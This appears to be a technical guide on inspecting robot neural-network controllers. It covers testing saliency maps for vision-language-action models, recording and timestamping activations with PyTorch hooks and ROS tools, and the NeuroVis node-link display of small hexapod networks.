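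To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues altered parts of the scene irrelevant to the task in 1,000 simulated episodes and checked whether each map changed most when the action changed most. For three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the new score and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention maps. Maps of token norms, which show the overall size of each token's list of numbers, had correlations of only 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40. The comparison somewhat favours the new score, because both the score and the test use squared changes in the action. Attention maps performed respectably given that they need only a single run.

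When Zhang and colleagues added noise to irrelevant regions, the token-norm map changed the least, with a similarity of 0.999 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.995 for the new score and 0.959 for attention. But the token-norm map was also the least faithful, so stability under noise is a poor reason to trust a map.

They also measured how much of the highest-scoring area lay on irrelevant things such as the background. The success rate tended to be lower when this share was higher (a correlation of −0.77 across 41 tasks and five random seeds). The model had trained on 18 of the tasks, where it succeeded 59% of the time, but not on the other 23, where it succeeded 24% of the time. Part of the correlation may reflect this difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

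Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their score relies on the controller having one preferred movement. If the robot could go around a cup on either side, masking a patch may switch it from one side to the other, and the large change in the action would be weak evidence that the patch matters.

### Letting the robot act on a masked image

A large change in one command doesn't necessarily make the robot fail. Agrawal and colleagues therefore had the robot carry out the commands computed from masked images. Each time Evo-1 planned a new chunk of actions, their program ranked the image patches again and either removed the highest-ranked ones or kept only those. As a control, it did the same with random patches, using the same starting noise for the actions. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO and on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. With a good map,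 the success rate is low when the highest-ranked patches are removed and high when only they are kept.

| Test | Random patches | Attention, early layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% removed | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% removed | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, top 30% removed | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
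| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, only top 70% kept | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

These are good results for saliency maps. On LIBERO, the robot still succeeded four times out of five with a random 30% of the image patches masked, but almost never with the 30% that GRAF-VLA ranked highest masked. This comparison also partly answers the objection that masked images are unnatural, since random masking is just as unnatural but reduced success far less.

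It is less clear which map is best. GRAF-VLA did best on Meta-World, but plain attention from the early layers did better on LIBERO when few patches were missing or kept. Attention averaged over all layers did worse than random patches in one Meta-World test. When Agrawal and colleagues instead measured only how far a single chunk of actions moved, the attention baseline did slightly better than GRAF-VLA on both benchmarks. They had also tuned GRAF-VLA's settings with the same masking test, using other random seeds, but had not tuned the baseline.

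The bright image corners described in the previous section remain unexplained. Agrawal and colleagues expect that removing such a corner would barely affect the robot, but they haven't tested this directly. A developer who sees a bright corner can remove only that corner and check whether the robot behaves differently.

### Cutting the route from image to action

*VLA-Trace* gives reason to doubt that an attention map shows what a controller relies on. In OpenVLA, the image patch with the most attention was on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5. Judging by attention alone, OpenVLA would seem to depend more on what it sees than π0.5 does.

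An attention knockout gave the opposite result. This intervention stops chosen tokens from taking information from certain other tokens, without changing the weights or the images. When the action tokens were cut off from the image tokens, π0.5's success rates on the four LIBERO suites fell from 93.5–99.5% to 0–4%. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 58% to 1% on the long tasks, but only from about 75% to 16–44% on the other suites, presumably because some image information had already reached its text tokens. Cutting the action tokens off from the text tokens reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero on every suite but hardly affected π0.5 outside the long tasks.

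Blocking only a newline token lowered OpenVLA's score by 0.4 points on average, compared with 70.5 for blocking the whole prompt, so the knockout itself doesn't break the model. However, blocking one token is a much smaller change than blocking a whole prompt. In π0.5, stopping image and text tokens from exchanging information reduced success on the long tasks from 93.5% to 0%, but additionally hiding the text from the action tokens raised it to 71.5%. The most likely reason is that text tokens without access to the image gave the action expert misleading information. Performance can therefore collapse after a knockout because a signal is corrupted, as well as because one is missing.

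*VLA-Trace* also suggests that a map highlighting the robot's own arm may be accurate for OpenVLA. Painting over the target object in the background colour lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 48 points on average, while painting over the whole robot lowered it by 69. Painting over the target lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 points.

### Maps that miss the landmark

The most negative results come from navigation robots. In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) assembled 7,228 samples in which an instruction names a visible landmark, such as a black chair, and a mask marks its position. They tested eight released models with maps based on attention, gradients and the product of the two. A map counted as finding the landmark if it put more of its total score inside the mask than inside nearly all copies of the mask placed elsewhere in the image.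 They then compared how often the maps found the landmark when the model's next action was acceptable and when it wasn't. Only two of 60 comparisons showed a positive association.

If the maps don't highlight a landmark, they could be wrong, or the models might not use the landmark. To test this, Sun and colleagues filled in the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the image and compared the effect with that of filling in an area of the same shape elsewhere. They ran 23 configurations, varying the model and whether they edited current images, past images or both. The models responded in all 23 when a uniform colour replaced the entire image, but responded more to the loss of the landmark than to the matched edit in only six. Most of the models may have been choosing acceptable actions without relying on the landmark, so a map that misses it could be correct. However, the landmark's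 outline can remain visible after the edit, so the other 17 configurations are inconclusive.

### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a map

The following steps test one claim about one saliency map, for example that the basket's position guides the arm in the soup can task.

1. Write the claim as a prediction about commands: if the basket moves five centimetres to the left, the point where the gripper opens will move left too.
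2. Run the unchanged observation several times with different starting noise, if the controller uses any. The spread of the commands sets the size of change that counts as an effect. Use the same noise in every later comparison.
3. Randomise the weights of the layers that produce the action and confirm that the command changes. Reject the method if the map, with its signs, stays the same.
4. Remove the top 10% and then the top 30% of patches, and compare the damage with that from several random sets of the same size. Reject the map if it does no better than the random sets.
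5. Move the real or simulated basket, and separately move an object that the map left dark by the same amount. Accept the claim only if the basket has the larger effect, in the predicted direction, from several starting positions.
6. Repeat the fifth step as full rollouts if the decision depends on whether the robot succeeds.

A saliency map that passes the test supports only the claim in the first step, and only for scenes like those tested. If the map fails at the third or fourth step, the developer can still answer the question by moving the basket, which doesn't require a map.

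## Deciding what to record and getting it out of the running robot

A developer can move a basket and watch how the arm responds without looking inside the network, but finding out why the arm moved as it did requires recording the network's activations. A large VLA produces too many activations to keep them all, so the developer has to choose which ones to keep based on the question they want to answer.

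### Matching questions to signals

| Developer's question | Ingredient | What to record | Useful display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this part connected to the motors? | Structure | The layers or connections and their weights, once per saved version | Network diagram |
| Why did the leg lift now? | Dynamics | Activations, sensor readings and commands at every update | Curves over time, next to the video |
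| What changed after training? | Plasticity | Weights before and after, or throughout the run if they change while the robot moves | Difference per connection or per layer |
| What is the robot still remembering? | Memory | Recurrent activity or stored memory vectors, with the inputs that came before | Curve that continues after the input ends |
| Did the network or the servo cause the error? | None (outside the network) | Commands and measured joint angles | Both curves on the same axes |

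If the hexapod lifts a middle leg at the wrong moment, the developer needs a recording of the rhythm generator, the delay line, that leg's motor neurons and the foot-contact readings, starting a few seconds before the lift. If the ripple of activity reached the motor neurons early, the developer can trace it back along the delay line. If the motor neurons were silent when the leg lifted, the fault is probably in the servo or the wiring.

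For the structure question, activations from a real rollout can be laid over the network diagram to show which connections are in use.

A recording of the controller's memory has to follow the controller's own rules for storing things. For example, *M2AdaptVLA* (2026) describes a VLA with a memory bank that starts each rollout empty. At each decision, the model reads the bank as the previous decision left it, then adds one entry. If the program has to retry a decision, it reuses the stored prediction and adds nothing to the bank. A recorder that counted every request as a new decision would show entries that the controller never stored.

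How long to record also depends on the question. Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. Explaining a single action may require recording only one update and its inputs, or a longer stretch if the controller has memory. Explaining a sequence requires a complete rollout, and explaining the whole policy requires rollouts from many different situations.

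### Attaching hooks to layers

In a small controller written by the developer, recording can be as simple as copying the array of activities after each update. Large models usually run on a software library such as PyTorch, which lets the developer record a layer without rewriting the model. The developer attaches a function called a hook to the layer, and PyTorch calls it with the layer's input and output whenever the layer runs.

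*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers a VLA by modifying its activations, so it first needs recordings of them from successful and failed rollouts. For π0.5, the program attaches hooks to four of the action expert's 18 layers, spread from the first to the last. At each of the four, one hook saves the layer's output, 1,024 numbers per token, and another saves the 4,096 numbers per token inside the feed-forward block. The hooks run in all ten rounds of correction and immediately copy the numbers from the graphics card to main memory. On LIBERO, with ten action tokens, this comes to 8.2 MB per run of the model before compression. The same procedure on all 16 layers of the action network in GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, produces about 48 MB per run.

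A second version of the program can also save attention weights. By default it keeps those from only the first, fifth and last rounds, although the model still computes all ten. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) likewise takes attention weights from three rounds to avoid storing the rest. Three rounds are enough to see roughly how an action takes shape, but not to find the round in which the model switched from one target to another.

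Averaging over tokens saves more space. COAST does this before its analysis, which leaves one list of 1,024 numbers per layer and round. The average can't show whether a change affected the first action in the chunk or the last, so a developer who may want to know that later needs to save each token's list.

The developer also has to choose a number format. π0.5 runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and COAST converts the model's layer outputs to 32 bits before saving them, which doubles the file size without adding information. The GR00T recordings use float16, another 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 65,504. Bfloat16 can, so a developer who converts from bfloat16 to float16 should check the file for infinities.

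Activations are of little use without a label. COAST's program runs the model in a separate collection mode, which rejects any request without details such as the task, episode and step number. It also saves the reward and whether the rollout succeeded. *COAST* recommends logging any steering applied to the model, since the robot's actions alone hardly reveal it. Without that log, a recording of a steered controller could be mistaken for a recording of the unsteered one.

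### Publishing activations as messages

On a ROS robot, the program can publish the recorded numbers on a topic, where other nodes can display or save them. The hook should only copy the numbers into a queue. A separate thread can then build and send the message, so the controller doesn't wait for the network connection. The message needs the run number, the layer, the round and the shape of the array as well as the values. NeuroVis has its own messages for small controllers.

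*Gridbot* (2018) describes a navigation robot whose neurons, synapses and dendrites were ROS nodes, updated every 10 milliseconds. The nodes exchanged messages on ROS topics, so ROS tools could record the signals between neurons without hooks. This design isn't practical for a VLA, which would need billions of such nodes.

Large arrays can also travel over a separate channel. The robot simulator in *Neurosim* (2026) sends heavy machine-learning data through a communication layer called Cortex, which a two-way bridge connects to ROS 2, the current generation of ROS. A developer can look at the heavy data in one viewer and ordinary ROS data in another, both synchronised to the same simulation.

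Some controllers don't communicate through ROS. In the COAST experiments, the model ran on a server that exchanged observations and actions with the simulator over WebSocket, a common web protocol. A ROS recording would miss such an exchange unless the developer also published it on a topic.

### Lining up the clocks

Suppose a 30 Hz camera takes a picture at 10.000 s. The network receives it at 10.010 s and finishes at 10.090 s, and the robot follows the resulting commands for the next half-second. *MOSAIC-VLA* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar processing time, about 80 ms per request, for π0.5 on a real arm. If the recorder stamps the activations with the time they are published, a viewer will place them next to the picture from 10.067 s, which the network hadn't received. A developer might then conclude that the network ignored a hand that had just entered the view.

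Each set of activations should therefore be stored with the time of the picture, the run's start and end times, and a run number. Each command should be stored with the same run number and its position in the chunk, so that a viewer can leave out the commands the robot never executed. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the model predicted 50 targets and the robot executed 15, so a plot of all 50 would mostly show movements the robot never made.

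The rounds of correction need an axis separate from the robot's clock. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running VLAs, notes that their time variable describes progress in generating the actions, not physical time. All ten rounds belong to the same observation, so a viewer that spreads them along the robot's clock makes it look as though the robot moved between rounds.

Sensors rarely take their readings at the same moment, so a controller has to match them up. *M2AdaptVLA* uses the front camera's timestamp as the reference, takes the nearest wrist-camera frames, and interpolates the joint positions. If a joint was at 0.30 rad four milliseconds before the picture and at 0.34 rad four milliseconds after it, the model receives 0.32 rad. The recorder should save this matched set, because you can't tell from the raw streams alone which values reached the network. *M2AdaptVLA* also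 sets missing force readings to zero and marks them as missing, instead of filling the gap with later ones. The recorder should do the same, or a lost message will look like a steady signal.

Rerun, an open-source viewer for robot data, can place one item on several timelines. Rerun's *Events and Timelines* gives the example of an image with a capture time, a receive time and a frame number. A developer could add the run number as another timeline and step through the network's decisions one at a time. If the robot and the model run on different computers, their clocks also have to agree, because a viewer can't correct for an unknown offset between them.

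### Working out the data rate

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. The large model has 32 layers with 4,096 values per token, like the language model in OpenVLA. Its 300 tokens are enough for one camera image and a short instruction.

| What the recorder keeps | Calculation | Data per second |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 activities and 200 weights of the hexapod | 350 values × 4 bytes × 40 updates | 56 kB |
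| Every layer of a large VLA | 32 layers × 4,096 values × 300 tokens × 2 bytes × 5 runs | 393 MB |
| One layer of the same VLA | 4,096 values × 300 tokens × 2 bytes × 5 runs | 12.3 MB |
| 64 features per token in that layer | 64 features × 300 tokens × 6 bytes × 5 runs | 576 kB |

Recording the hexapod for an hour takes about 200 MB, so there is no reason to leave anything out. Recording the VLA for an hour takes 1.4 TB if we assume 300 tokens, which may be too few. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a setup with two cameras and up to 64 text tokens. It uses 576 tokens in all, after its developers cut the number from 968. At the same width and depth, 576 tokens would produce 755 MB/s, or about 2.7 TB an hour.

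Recording only one layer reduces the data rate by a factor of 32. Replacing that layer's values with sparse features, which a later section explains, reduces it by another factor of 21. Each feature takes six bytes, four to identify it and two for its strength. These reductions depend on choosing the right layer, and the developer may not know which one that is before looking at the data.

Some parts of a VLA need recording more often than others. In models like π0, the backbone processes the image and text tokens once per run, and the program reuses the stored result in every round of correction, so one copy per run is enough. The action tokens change in all ten rounds, so they need recording each time. For π0's action expert, the 9 million numbers per chunk mentioned earlier take 18 MB at two bytes each, or 37 MB/s at two chunks per second. An ordinary solid-state drive can keep up with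 that.

Small controllers have a different problem, which is that they can update faster than the display redraws. If a controller updates 500 times a second and the display 40 times, the viewer misses 92% of the updates. The updates that are shown can also be misleading, because an oscillation at 39 Hz, sampled 40 times a second, looks like one at 1 Hz. The program should record every update and send them in batches, for example 20 messages a second with 25 updates each. The display can then draw the full curve, even if it redraws less often than the controller updates.

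### Streaming live or saving for later

A live display helps catch faults that would ruin a recording session. *Native Foxglove Visualization in LeRobot* (Shtylman, 2026) mentions a dead camera, a stuck joint and a misaligned gripper, which are all better found before recording fifty episodes. The display can also show a few neurons or one summary number per layer with little overhead. A failure that lasts a tenth of a second is too fast to follow live, so the program can instead keep the last ten seconds in memory and save them when something goes wrong. This takes about 4 GB for the large VLA in the table.

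The developer can often save the model's inputs instead of its activations and recompute the activations later by running the same model on those inputs. Zhou and colleagues did this with their real robot. Each input consisted of two camera images, seven numbers for the state of the arm and gripper, and the instruction. Uncompressed, the images take 1.8 MB per run of the model, or less than 4 MB/s at two runs per second. With the inputs on disk, the developer can attach hooks to any layer without having to keep up with the robot, and can return to record another layer if needed.

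The second run has to start from the same conditions as the first. The developer needs the weights as they were during the run, the same starting noise and, if the controller has memory, the contents of that memory before the run. The images should be the ones the network received, saved without lossy compression such as JPEG. Recreating them in a simulator isn't safe either, because when Zhou and colleagues restored identical simulated states, the rendered images could still differ by one brightness level out of 256.

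Playing back a ROS recording doesn't guarantee an identical run. ROS 2's *Recording and playing back data* notes that a simulated turtle follows its recorded path only approximately, because the simulation is sensitive to small changes in timing. The player also orders messages by when the recorder received them, unless it is set to use the time they were sent. To reproduce a network's activations, a developer should feed it the saved inputs in order of run number rather than by timestamp.

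### What the standard tools show

None of the common robot tools displays the inside of a neural network by default, and they differ in how much work it takes to add such a display.

| Tool | What it accepts | What it shows by default | How to add the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS 2 bag | Topics, services and actions | Nothing, since it records and replays | Publish activations on a topic |
| RViz | ROS messages | Robot model, camera images, maps, paths | Convert activations to shapes, or write a new display |
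| Foxglove | Live ROS data and recorded files | Camera images, 3D scenes, logs, plots of chosen values | Publish activations and choose which to plot |
| Rerun | Data logged from code, and MCAP files | Common ROS 2 message types | Log activations as arrays, charts or graphs |
| LeRobot with Foxglove | LeRobot's live data and datasets | Camera images, joint positions, actions | Add a topic for activations |

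The command-line tool ros2 bag saves messages in a file, usually in MCAP format. Its option for recording all topics misses any activation that no node publishes. Services and actions, which are ROS's forms of request and reply, appear in the file only if the developer has switched on introspection for them. The tool can start a new file after a set time or size, so that a corrupted file doesn't destroy the whole recording.

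RViz is the standard 3D viewer for ROS. ROS 2's *RViz User Guide* lists more than twenty built-in displays. None is for neural networks, but one shows the effort at each rotating joint, which helps with the servo question. ROS 2's *Building a Custom RViz Display* describes two ways to show other data. Converting the data to markers, which are simple shapes such as spheres and arrows, is quick but increases network traffic and limits what the picture can show. Writing a new display takes more work but gives a richer result. For 150 neurons, coloured spheres are probably good enough.

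Foxglove is a viewer that runs in a browser or on the desktop. According to the ROS 2 guide to Foxglove, its Plot panel can draw any numeric value in a message, so a developer can plot a published activation without writing display code. The nodes in Foxglove's Topic Graph panel are the robot's programs. The whole neural network may be inside one of these nodes, though a newcomer could easily mistake the graph for a picture of the controller.

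Rerun comes closest to a general network display. It accepts arrays of any shape, bar charts and curves, and its *GraphNodes* shows how to draw nodes with labels, colours and sizes, and the edges between them. Edges are undirected by default, so the developer has to make them directed to show which way signals travel in a controller. Rerun opens MCAP files directly and draws common ROS 2 messages, but the developer has to add a view by hand for a custom message. Showing live ROS data requires a small ROS node that subscribes to the topics and passes the data to Rerun.

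Version 0.6.0 of LeRobot, a software library for training and running robot controllers, added built-in support for Foxglove in July 2026. According to Shtylman, one setting streams camera images, joint positions and actions while a trained controller runs, and users can search recorded episodes like a video. The replay also includes the reward and whether the episode succeeded. He doesn't list activations among the topics, but the shared timeline is a good place to add them because it already has the images and actions.

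### How recording can disturb the robot

The most obvious disturbance is delay, because the controller may have to wait while a hook copies activations to main memory. One run of the large VLA in the table produces 79 MB, which takes 8 milliseconds to copy at an assumed 10 GB/s. That is a tenth of an 80-millisecond run, not counting the time to write the data to disk. While the controller waits, the robot continues with older commands.

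The viewer can also compete with the controller for hardware. The *ROS 2* documentation from Stereolabs, which makes depth cameras, advises against running RViz on a robot's embedded Nvidia Jetson computer because it can slow down the other nodes. Running the viewer on a separate computer avoids this, but then the data has to cross a network.

Messages can get lost between the robot and the viewer. Foxglove's ROS bridge drops messages when the data waiting for a viewer reaches 10 MB, to keep the viewer from falling further behind. The activations from one run of the large VLA are almost eight times that size. The bridge also queues at most 25 messages per topic by default, which covers only 50 milliseconds at 500 messages a second. Developers can raise these limits or restrict the bridge to selected topics. Compression is usually a poor remedy because it takes processor time and saves little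 on robot data. Numbering the messages lets developers see when some are missing. *Rewire*, a closed-source bridge from ROS 2 to Rerun, reports the rate, delay and losses for each topic.

The way the model runs causes a less visible disturbance. PyTorch can execute operations one by one (eager mode) or compile the model into faster code beforehand. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023) explains that hooks generally work if the developer attaches them before compiling and doesn't change them afterward. By default, later additions or changes to the hooks have no effect on the compiled program, so the recording may be missing. A setting makes the program check for changes, which slows it somewhat. For certain layers, a hook also forces PyTorch to run that part outside the compiled code, which can slow the model considerably. *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a discussion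 on PyTorch's forum, suggests excluding the hook's code from compilation, or wrapping it in a custom operator to avoid breaking up the compiled program.

Recording attention weights often requires eager mode, because fast attention code doesn't store the full table of weights. The recording then comes from a slightly different program than the one that controls the robot. Compiled code may combine operations or add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors.

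Zhou and colleagues tested whether attaching the observer or switching from compiled to eager execution changed π0.5's actions. Their robot ran compiled code, but they measured the model's attention in eager mode, using saved inputs from two tasks and the same starting noise each time. Attaching the observer left the actions bit-for-bit identical on a fixed set of check inputs. But the joint commands from eager and compiled execution had a root mean square difference of 0.0026 rad on one task and 0.0019 rad on the other.

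An error of 0.0026 rad in one joint shifts a gripper half a metre from that joint by 1.3 millimetres. That was acceptable for Zhou and colleagues, who were studying the effect of merging image tokens, which changed the commands by 0.023 to 0.057 rad, but it might be too much for someone investigating why a peg misses its hole by a millimetre. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues also used saved inputs, so it can't show whether small differences grow once the robot acts on them and sees a slightly different scene.

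Comparing actions on saved inputs doesn't measure timing either. An observer could double the duration of each run and still pass the test, while a real robot would be acting on older images. A developer can check for both risks by running the same inputs through the compiled model, the eager model and the eager model with hooks, and then measuring the delay from camera to command on the robot with recording on and off.

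## Drawing every neuron of a small controller

A small controller fits on one screen. The hexapod's network has 150 neurons and 200 connections, so it produces only 350 numbers per update. NeuroVis, the tool from the hexapod example, draws each neuron as a circle and each connection as a line, and redraws them all while the robot walks. Its developers wanted to show structure, dynamics, plasticity and memory in one live picture, because every display they had reviewed left out at least part of one of them.

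### Earlier drawings of networks

The most common drawing of a network is a node-link diagram, with neurons as nodes and weights as links. According to the survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), the colour or thickness of a link can show the size and sign of its weight. These diagrams work well for smaller networks but scale badly.

A still diagram shows a network's structure but not how the robot uses it. *Achieving Connectivity Between Wide Areas Through Self-Organising Robot Swarm Using Embodied Evolution* (2018) used such diagrams to check a method that evolves a controller's wiring along with its weights. The software drew one robot's network at the start and end of a simulation, and comparing the two drawings shows which connections evolution added.

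Other displays also show the neurons' activity. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes one for game-playing agents that redraws the network for every frame of the game. Neurons above a certain activity light up in red, along with their outgoing connections. The program never draws weights below a threshold, which makes the picture easier to read but can hide weak connections that matter together. For example, a threshold of 0.05 would hide a hundred connections with weights of 0.04. If their inputs were equally active, those connections would together have four times the effect of a single connection with a weight of 1.

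Topography maps show activity where it occurs in a brain. *Interactive visualization of brain-scale spiking activity* (Nowke, Hentschel and colleagues, 2013) describes VisNEST, which combines anatomy with simulated spikes, the brief pulses that biological neurons send. Srisuchinnawong and colleagues object that the maps they reviewed show snapshots of activity but not how it spreads or how the connections change. A robot's network also has no anatomy to follow, so its designer has to choose where each neuron goes.

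Some tools already showed weights changing. *In situ TensorView* (2018), built for image-recognition networks rather than for a robot in motion, displays weights and activations during training. One of its views draws the changing weights as a path, and a path that stops early can mean that the learning rate is too high.

### Four visual rules

NeuroVis draws a node-link diagram and recalculates four visual properties at every timestep. In the formulas for these properties, a_i is the activity of the sending neuron i, and w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron j.

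Neuron colour: NC_i[t] = clip(−1, γ_NC · a_i[t], 1)

Connection colour: CC_ij[t] = clip(−1, γ_CC · a_i[t] · w_ij[t], 1)

Thickness: CT_ij[t] = |γ_CT · w_ij[t]|

Glow: LI_ij[t] = |γ_LI · w_ij[t] − w_ij[t−1]|

The clip function replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. On the colour scale, −1 is red, 0 is grey and 1 is green. Each γ is a gain, which sets how strongly a number affects the picture. The glow is a yellow outline around a connection whose weight is changing.

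If a neuron has an activity of −0.8, a connection has a weight of −0.5, and all the gains are 1, the weight changes to −0.6 at the next step.

| Property | Calculation | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the sending neuron | −0.8 | Strong red |
| Colour of the connection | −0.8 × −0.5 = +0.4 | Pale green |
| Thickness of the connection | \|−0.5\| = 0.5 | Medium line |
| Glow when the weight changes | \|−0.6 − (−0.5)\| = 0.1 | Faint yellow outline |

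If the sender's activity stays the same, the connection then becomes slightly greener (+0.48) and slightly thicker (0.6).

NeuroVis differs from earlier displays mainly in how it colours connections. Earlier displays gave each connection a fixed colour for the sign of its weight, and they didn't all use the same colours. Srisuchinnawong and colleagues note that a 2007 display used red arrows for positive weights, while a 2019 display used red for negative weights. In both, a viewer who wants to know why a neuron is active has to mentally multiply the sender's activity by the weight. NeuroVis colours each connection by the sign of that product, so a green line means the connection is pushing the receiving neuron's activity up, and a red line means it is pushing it down.

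The glow formula appears here as the paper prints it, but it is almost certainly wrong, because it applies the gain only to the first weight. This makes no difference when the gain is 1, but learning usually changes weights by small amounts, so a visible glow needs a larger gain. If a weight moves from −0.5 to −0.504 and the gain is 100, scaling the difference gives a glow of 0.4, whereas the printed formula gives 49.9. The printed formula would give 49.5 even if the weight hadn't changed. The paper describes connections that stop glowing once their weights settle, so the intended formula is presumably γ_LI · |w_ij[t] − w_ij[t−1]|, and a reimplementation of the display would probably need that version.

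The other gains need care too. With the weights given earlier, the two-neuron rhythm generator's activity settles at only about ±0.07. At a gain of 1, both neurons would look almost grey, while a gain of 14 would use nearly the full colour range. If the gain is too high, clipping hides differences, so activities of 0.6 and 0.9 look identical at a gain of 2. Recordings that a developer wants to compare must use the same gains.

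### What the picture hides

Colouring connections by their effect hides the sign of the weight. An activity of +0.8 and a weight of +0.5 also produce a green line with a colour of +0.4 and a thickness of 0.5. To tell the two cases apart, the viewer has to look at the sending neuron. If the neuron is red and the line is green, the weight is negative. When the neuron is silent, the line is grey and the weight's sign can't be seen. In the hexapod, this affects the chain of neurons that responds to obstacles, as long as the robot doesn't hit one.

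The colours of the incoming lines also don't fully explain a neuron's activity. None of the four rules includes the bias, so a neuron with a large positive bias can be green while all its inputs are grey. A line's colour at time t shows a signal that won't affect the receiving neuron until t + 1, while the neuron's colour at t results from signals at t − 1. A paused video can therefore correctly show green lines entering a red neuron.

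The glow looks the same whether a weight is growing or shrinking, because the formula takes the absolute value. To tell which, the viewer has to see whether the line gets thicker or thinner. Even that can mislead, since a line whose weight goes from −0.2 to +0.2 ends up as thick as before.

About one man in twelve has difficulty telling red from green, so a scale that runs from red to green is a poor choice. Blue and orange would be safer, and the formulas could stay the same.

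### Fitting a signal with eight kernels

Srisuchinnawong and colleagues first tested the display on a network that learns to produce a repeating signal, such as one that can drive a robot's leg. The two-neuron rhythm generator, C1 and C2, feeds eight neurons called kernels (K1 to K8). Each kernel has a Gaussian activation function, so it is most active when C1 and C2 are close to a particular pair of values. An output neuron, O, takes a weighted sum of the kernels' activities. As C1 and C2 cycle, different kernels become active in turn, and their weights set the output at each point in the cycle.

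Only the eight weights between the kernels and the output change. At every step, the program compares the output with a target signal T and adjusts each weight by

Δw_i = 0.01 · K_i[t] · (T[t] − O[t])

A kernel's weight changes in proportion to the kernel's activity when the error occurs, so an inactive kernel keeps its weight. Eighteen seconds into the published video, the error is −0.4, and the lines from K2 and K3 to the output glow. The rule allows a change of at most 0.004 at that moment, which is why the gain matters. By 1:42, the error has shrunk to −0.1, the glow has disappeared, and the red line from K2 has thickened.

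That line is easy to read because a Gaussian neuron's activity is never negative, so a red line must have a negative weight. The lines into the kernels are much less helpful. All eight kernels receive the same two signals but respond differently, because each compares the signals with its own preferred values. A kernel can therefore be inactive even when both lines into it are green. The developers' claim that a viewer needs to consider only the inputs to see why a neuron is active is true of neurons that sum their inputs, but not of these kernels.

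After training, the thicknesses of the eight lines roughly show the shape of the learned signal. Srisuchinnawong and colleagues trained the network on two targets and got a different pattern of thick and thin lines for each. This illustrates long-term memory well, but it relies on an unusually orderly design in which each kernel handles one part of the cycle. In most networks, many weights contribute to every part of the output.

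The short-term memory example uses an even smaller network, in which an input neuron excites an output neuron that also connects to itself. The output neuron stays green for several seconds after the input disappears. NeuroVis has no separate mark for this kind of memory, so the viewer has to notice that the colour persists while the line from the input is grey.

They also compared the display with cross-correlation and mutual information, two standard measures of how neurons work together. The table shows their results for two pairs of kernels. A neuron counted as active when the size of its activity exceeded 0.05.

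| Measure | K2 and K3 | K2 and K4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time active together | 2.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Correlation | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Mutual information | 1.39 | 0.78 |

All three measures rank the pairs in the same order, partly because they all depend on how often the neurons are active at the same time. The paper concludes that NeuroVis can be used in place of the other two, but that goes too far, because the first pair's lead varies from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 5 depending on the measure. A viewer who watches coloured circles for a minute or two also won't measure overlaps to a tenth of a second. Someone who needs those numbers should calculate them from the recording.

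### Two walking robots

In the second test, a simulated hexapod learned to walk with almost the same network, which had 12 neurons and 28 connections. Four connections were inside the rhythm generator, 16 led from there to the kernels, and eight led from the kernels to the output. Training changed only the last eight. The program varied the output at random, and after each round it adjusted the weights according to whether the robot had walked farther than its recent average. Srisuchinnawong and colleagues then transferred the network to a physical hexapod.

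The weights here change once per training round, not at every step as in the signal-fitting network. The glow depends on the change between two consecutive timesteps, so by the formula it would last only one timestep. At 40 frames per second, that is at most 25 milliseconds, which a viewer can easily miss. The slow change in thickness is a better guide to what the robot has learned.

The third test used the adaptive hexapod controller with 150 neurons. The neurons' positions on the screen correspond to the robot's legs, so a viewer can compare the two. The gait is visible in the delay line between the rhythm generator and the legs. If a signal takes D updates to travel along the line and the rhythm repeats every P updates, the line contains D/P ripples at once. With a travel time of 60 updates, for example, periods of 60, 30 and 20 updates would produce one, two and three ripples.

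The ripples appear in six neurons, DL6 to DL11. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of them lifts one leg.

| Rhythm | Ripples | Active neurons | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | One at a time | Wave: one leg lifts at a time |
| Medium | 2 | Two, three places apart | Caterpillar: two legs lift together |
| Fast | 3 | Every second one | Tripod: three legs lift together |

The published video shows all three gaits in about half a minute. A developer who sees three ripples in the drawing but only two legs in the air knows to look later in the circuit, at the motor neurons or the servos. Plotting the six activities as curves would show the same information, but the viewer would have to compare six lines to find a pattern that is obvious in the drawing.

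In the same video, the connections along the obstacle chain thicken during the lesson and stay thick afterward. On a soft floor, the neurons that control leg length settle at a new colour.

In each of these examples, the designers already knew how the network worked and used NeuroVis to illustrate it. The paper reports no case where the display revealed an unknown fault or where someone used it to predict what a robot would do next. The tests therefore show that NeuroVis can display known mechanisms, but not that it can uncover unknown ones.

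### Connecting NeuroVis to a robot

NeuroVis is a ROS node. In the hexapod experiment, it was a Python program on a separate computer, and it received messages from the C++ node that ran the neural network on the robot. The controller only has to publish its numbers and doesn't need any drawing code.

The paper's diagram of the interface names three kinds of message: the neurons' names, their connections and their activity. The tool's page by Srisuchinnawong and colleagues lists six topics, some of them optional:

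| Topic | Content | When it needs sending |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron name | A label for each circle | Once |
| Connection | Which neurons to join with lines | Once, unless the wiring changes |
| Neuron activity | The numbers behind the colours | At every update |
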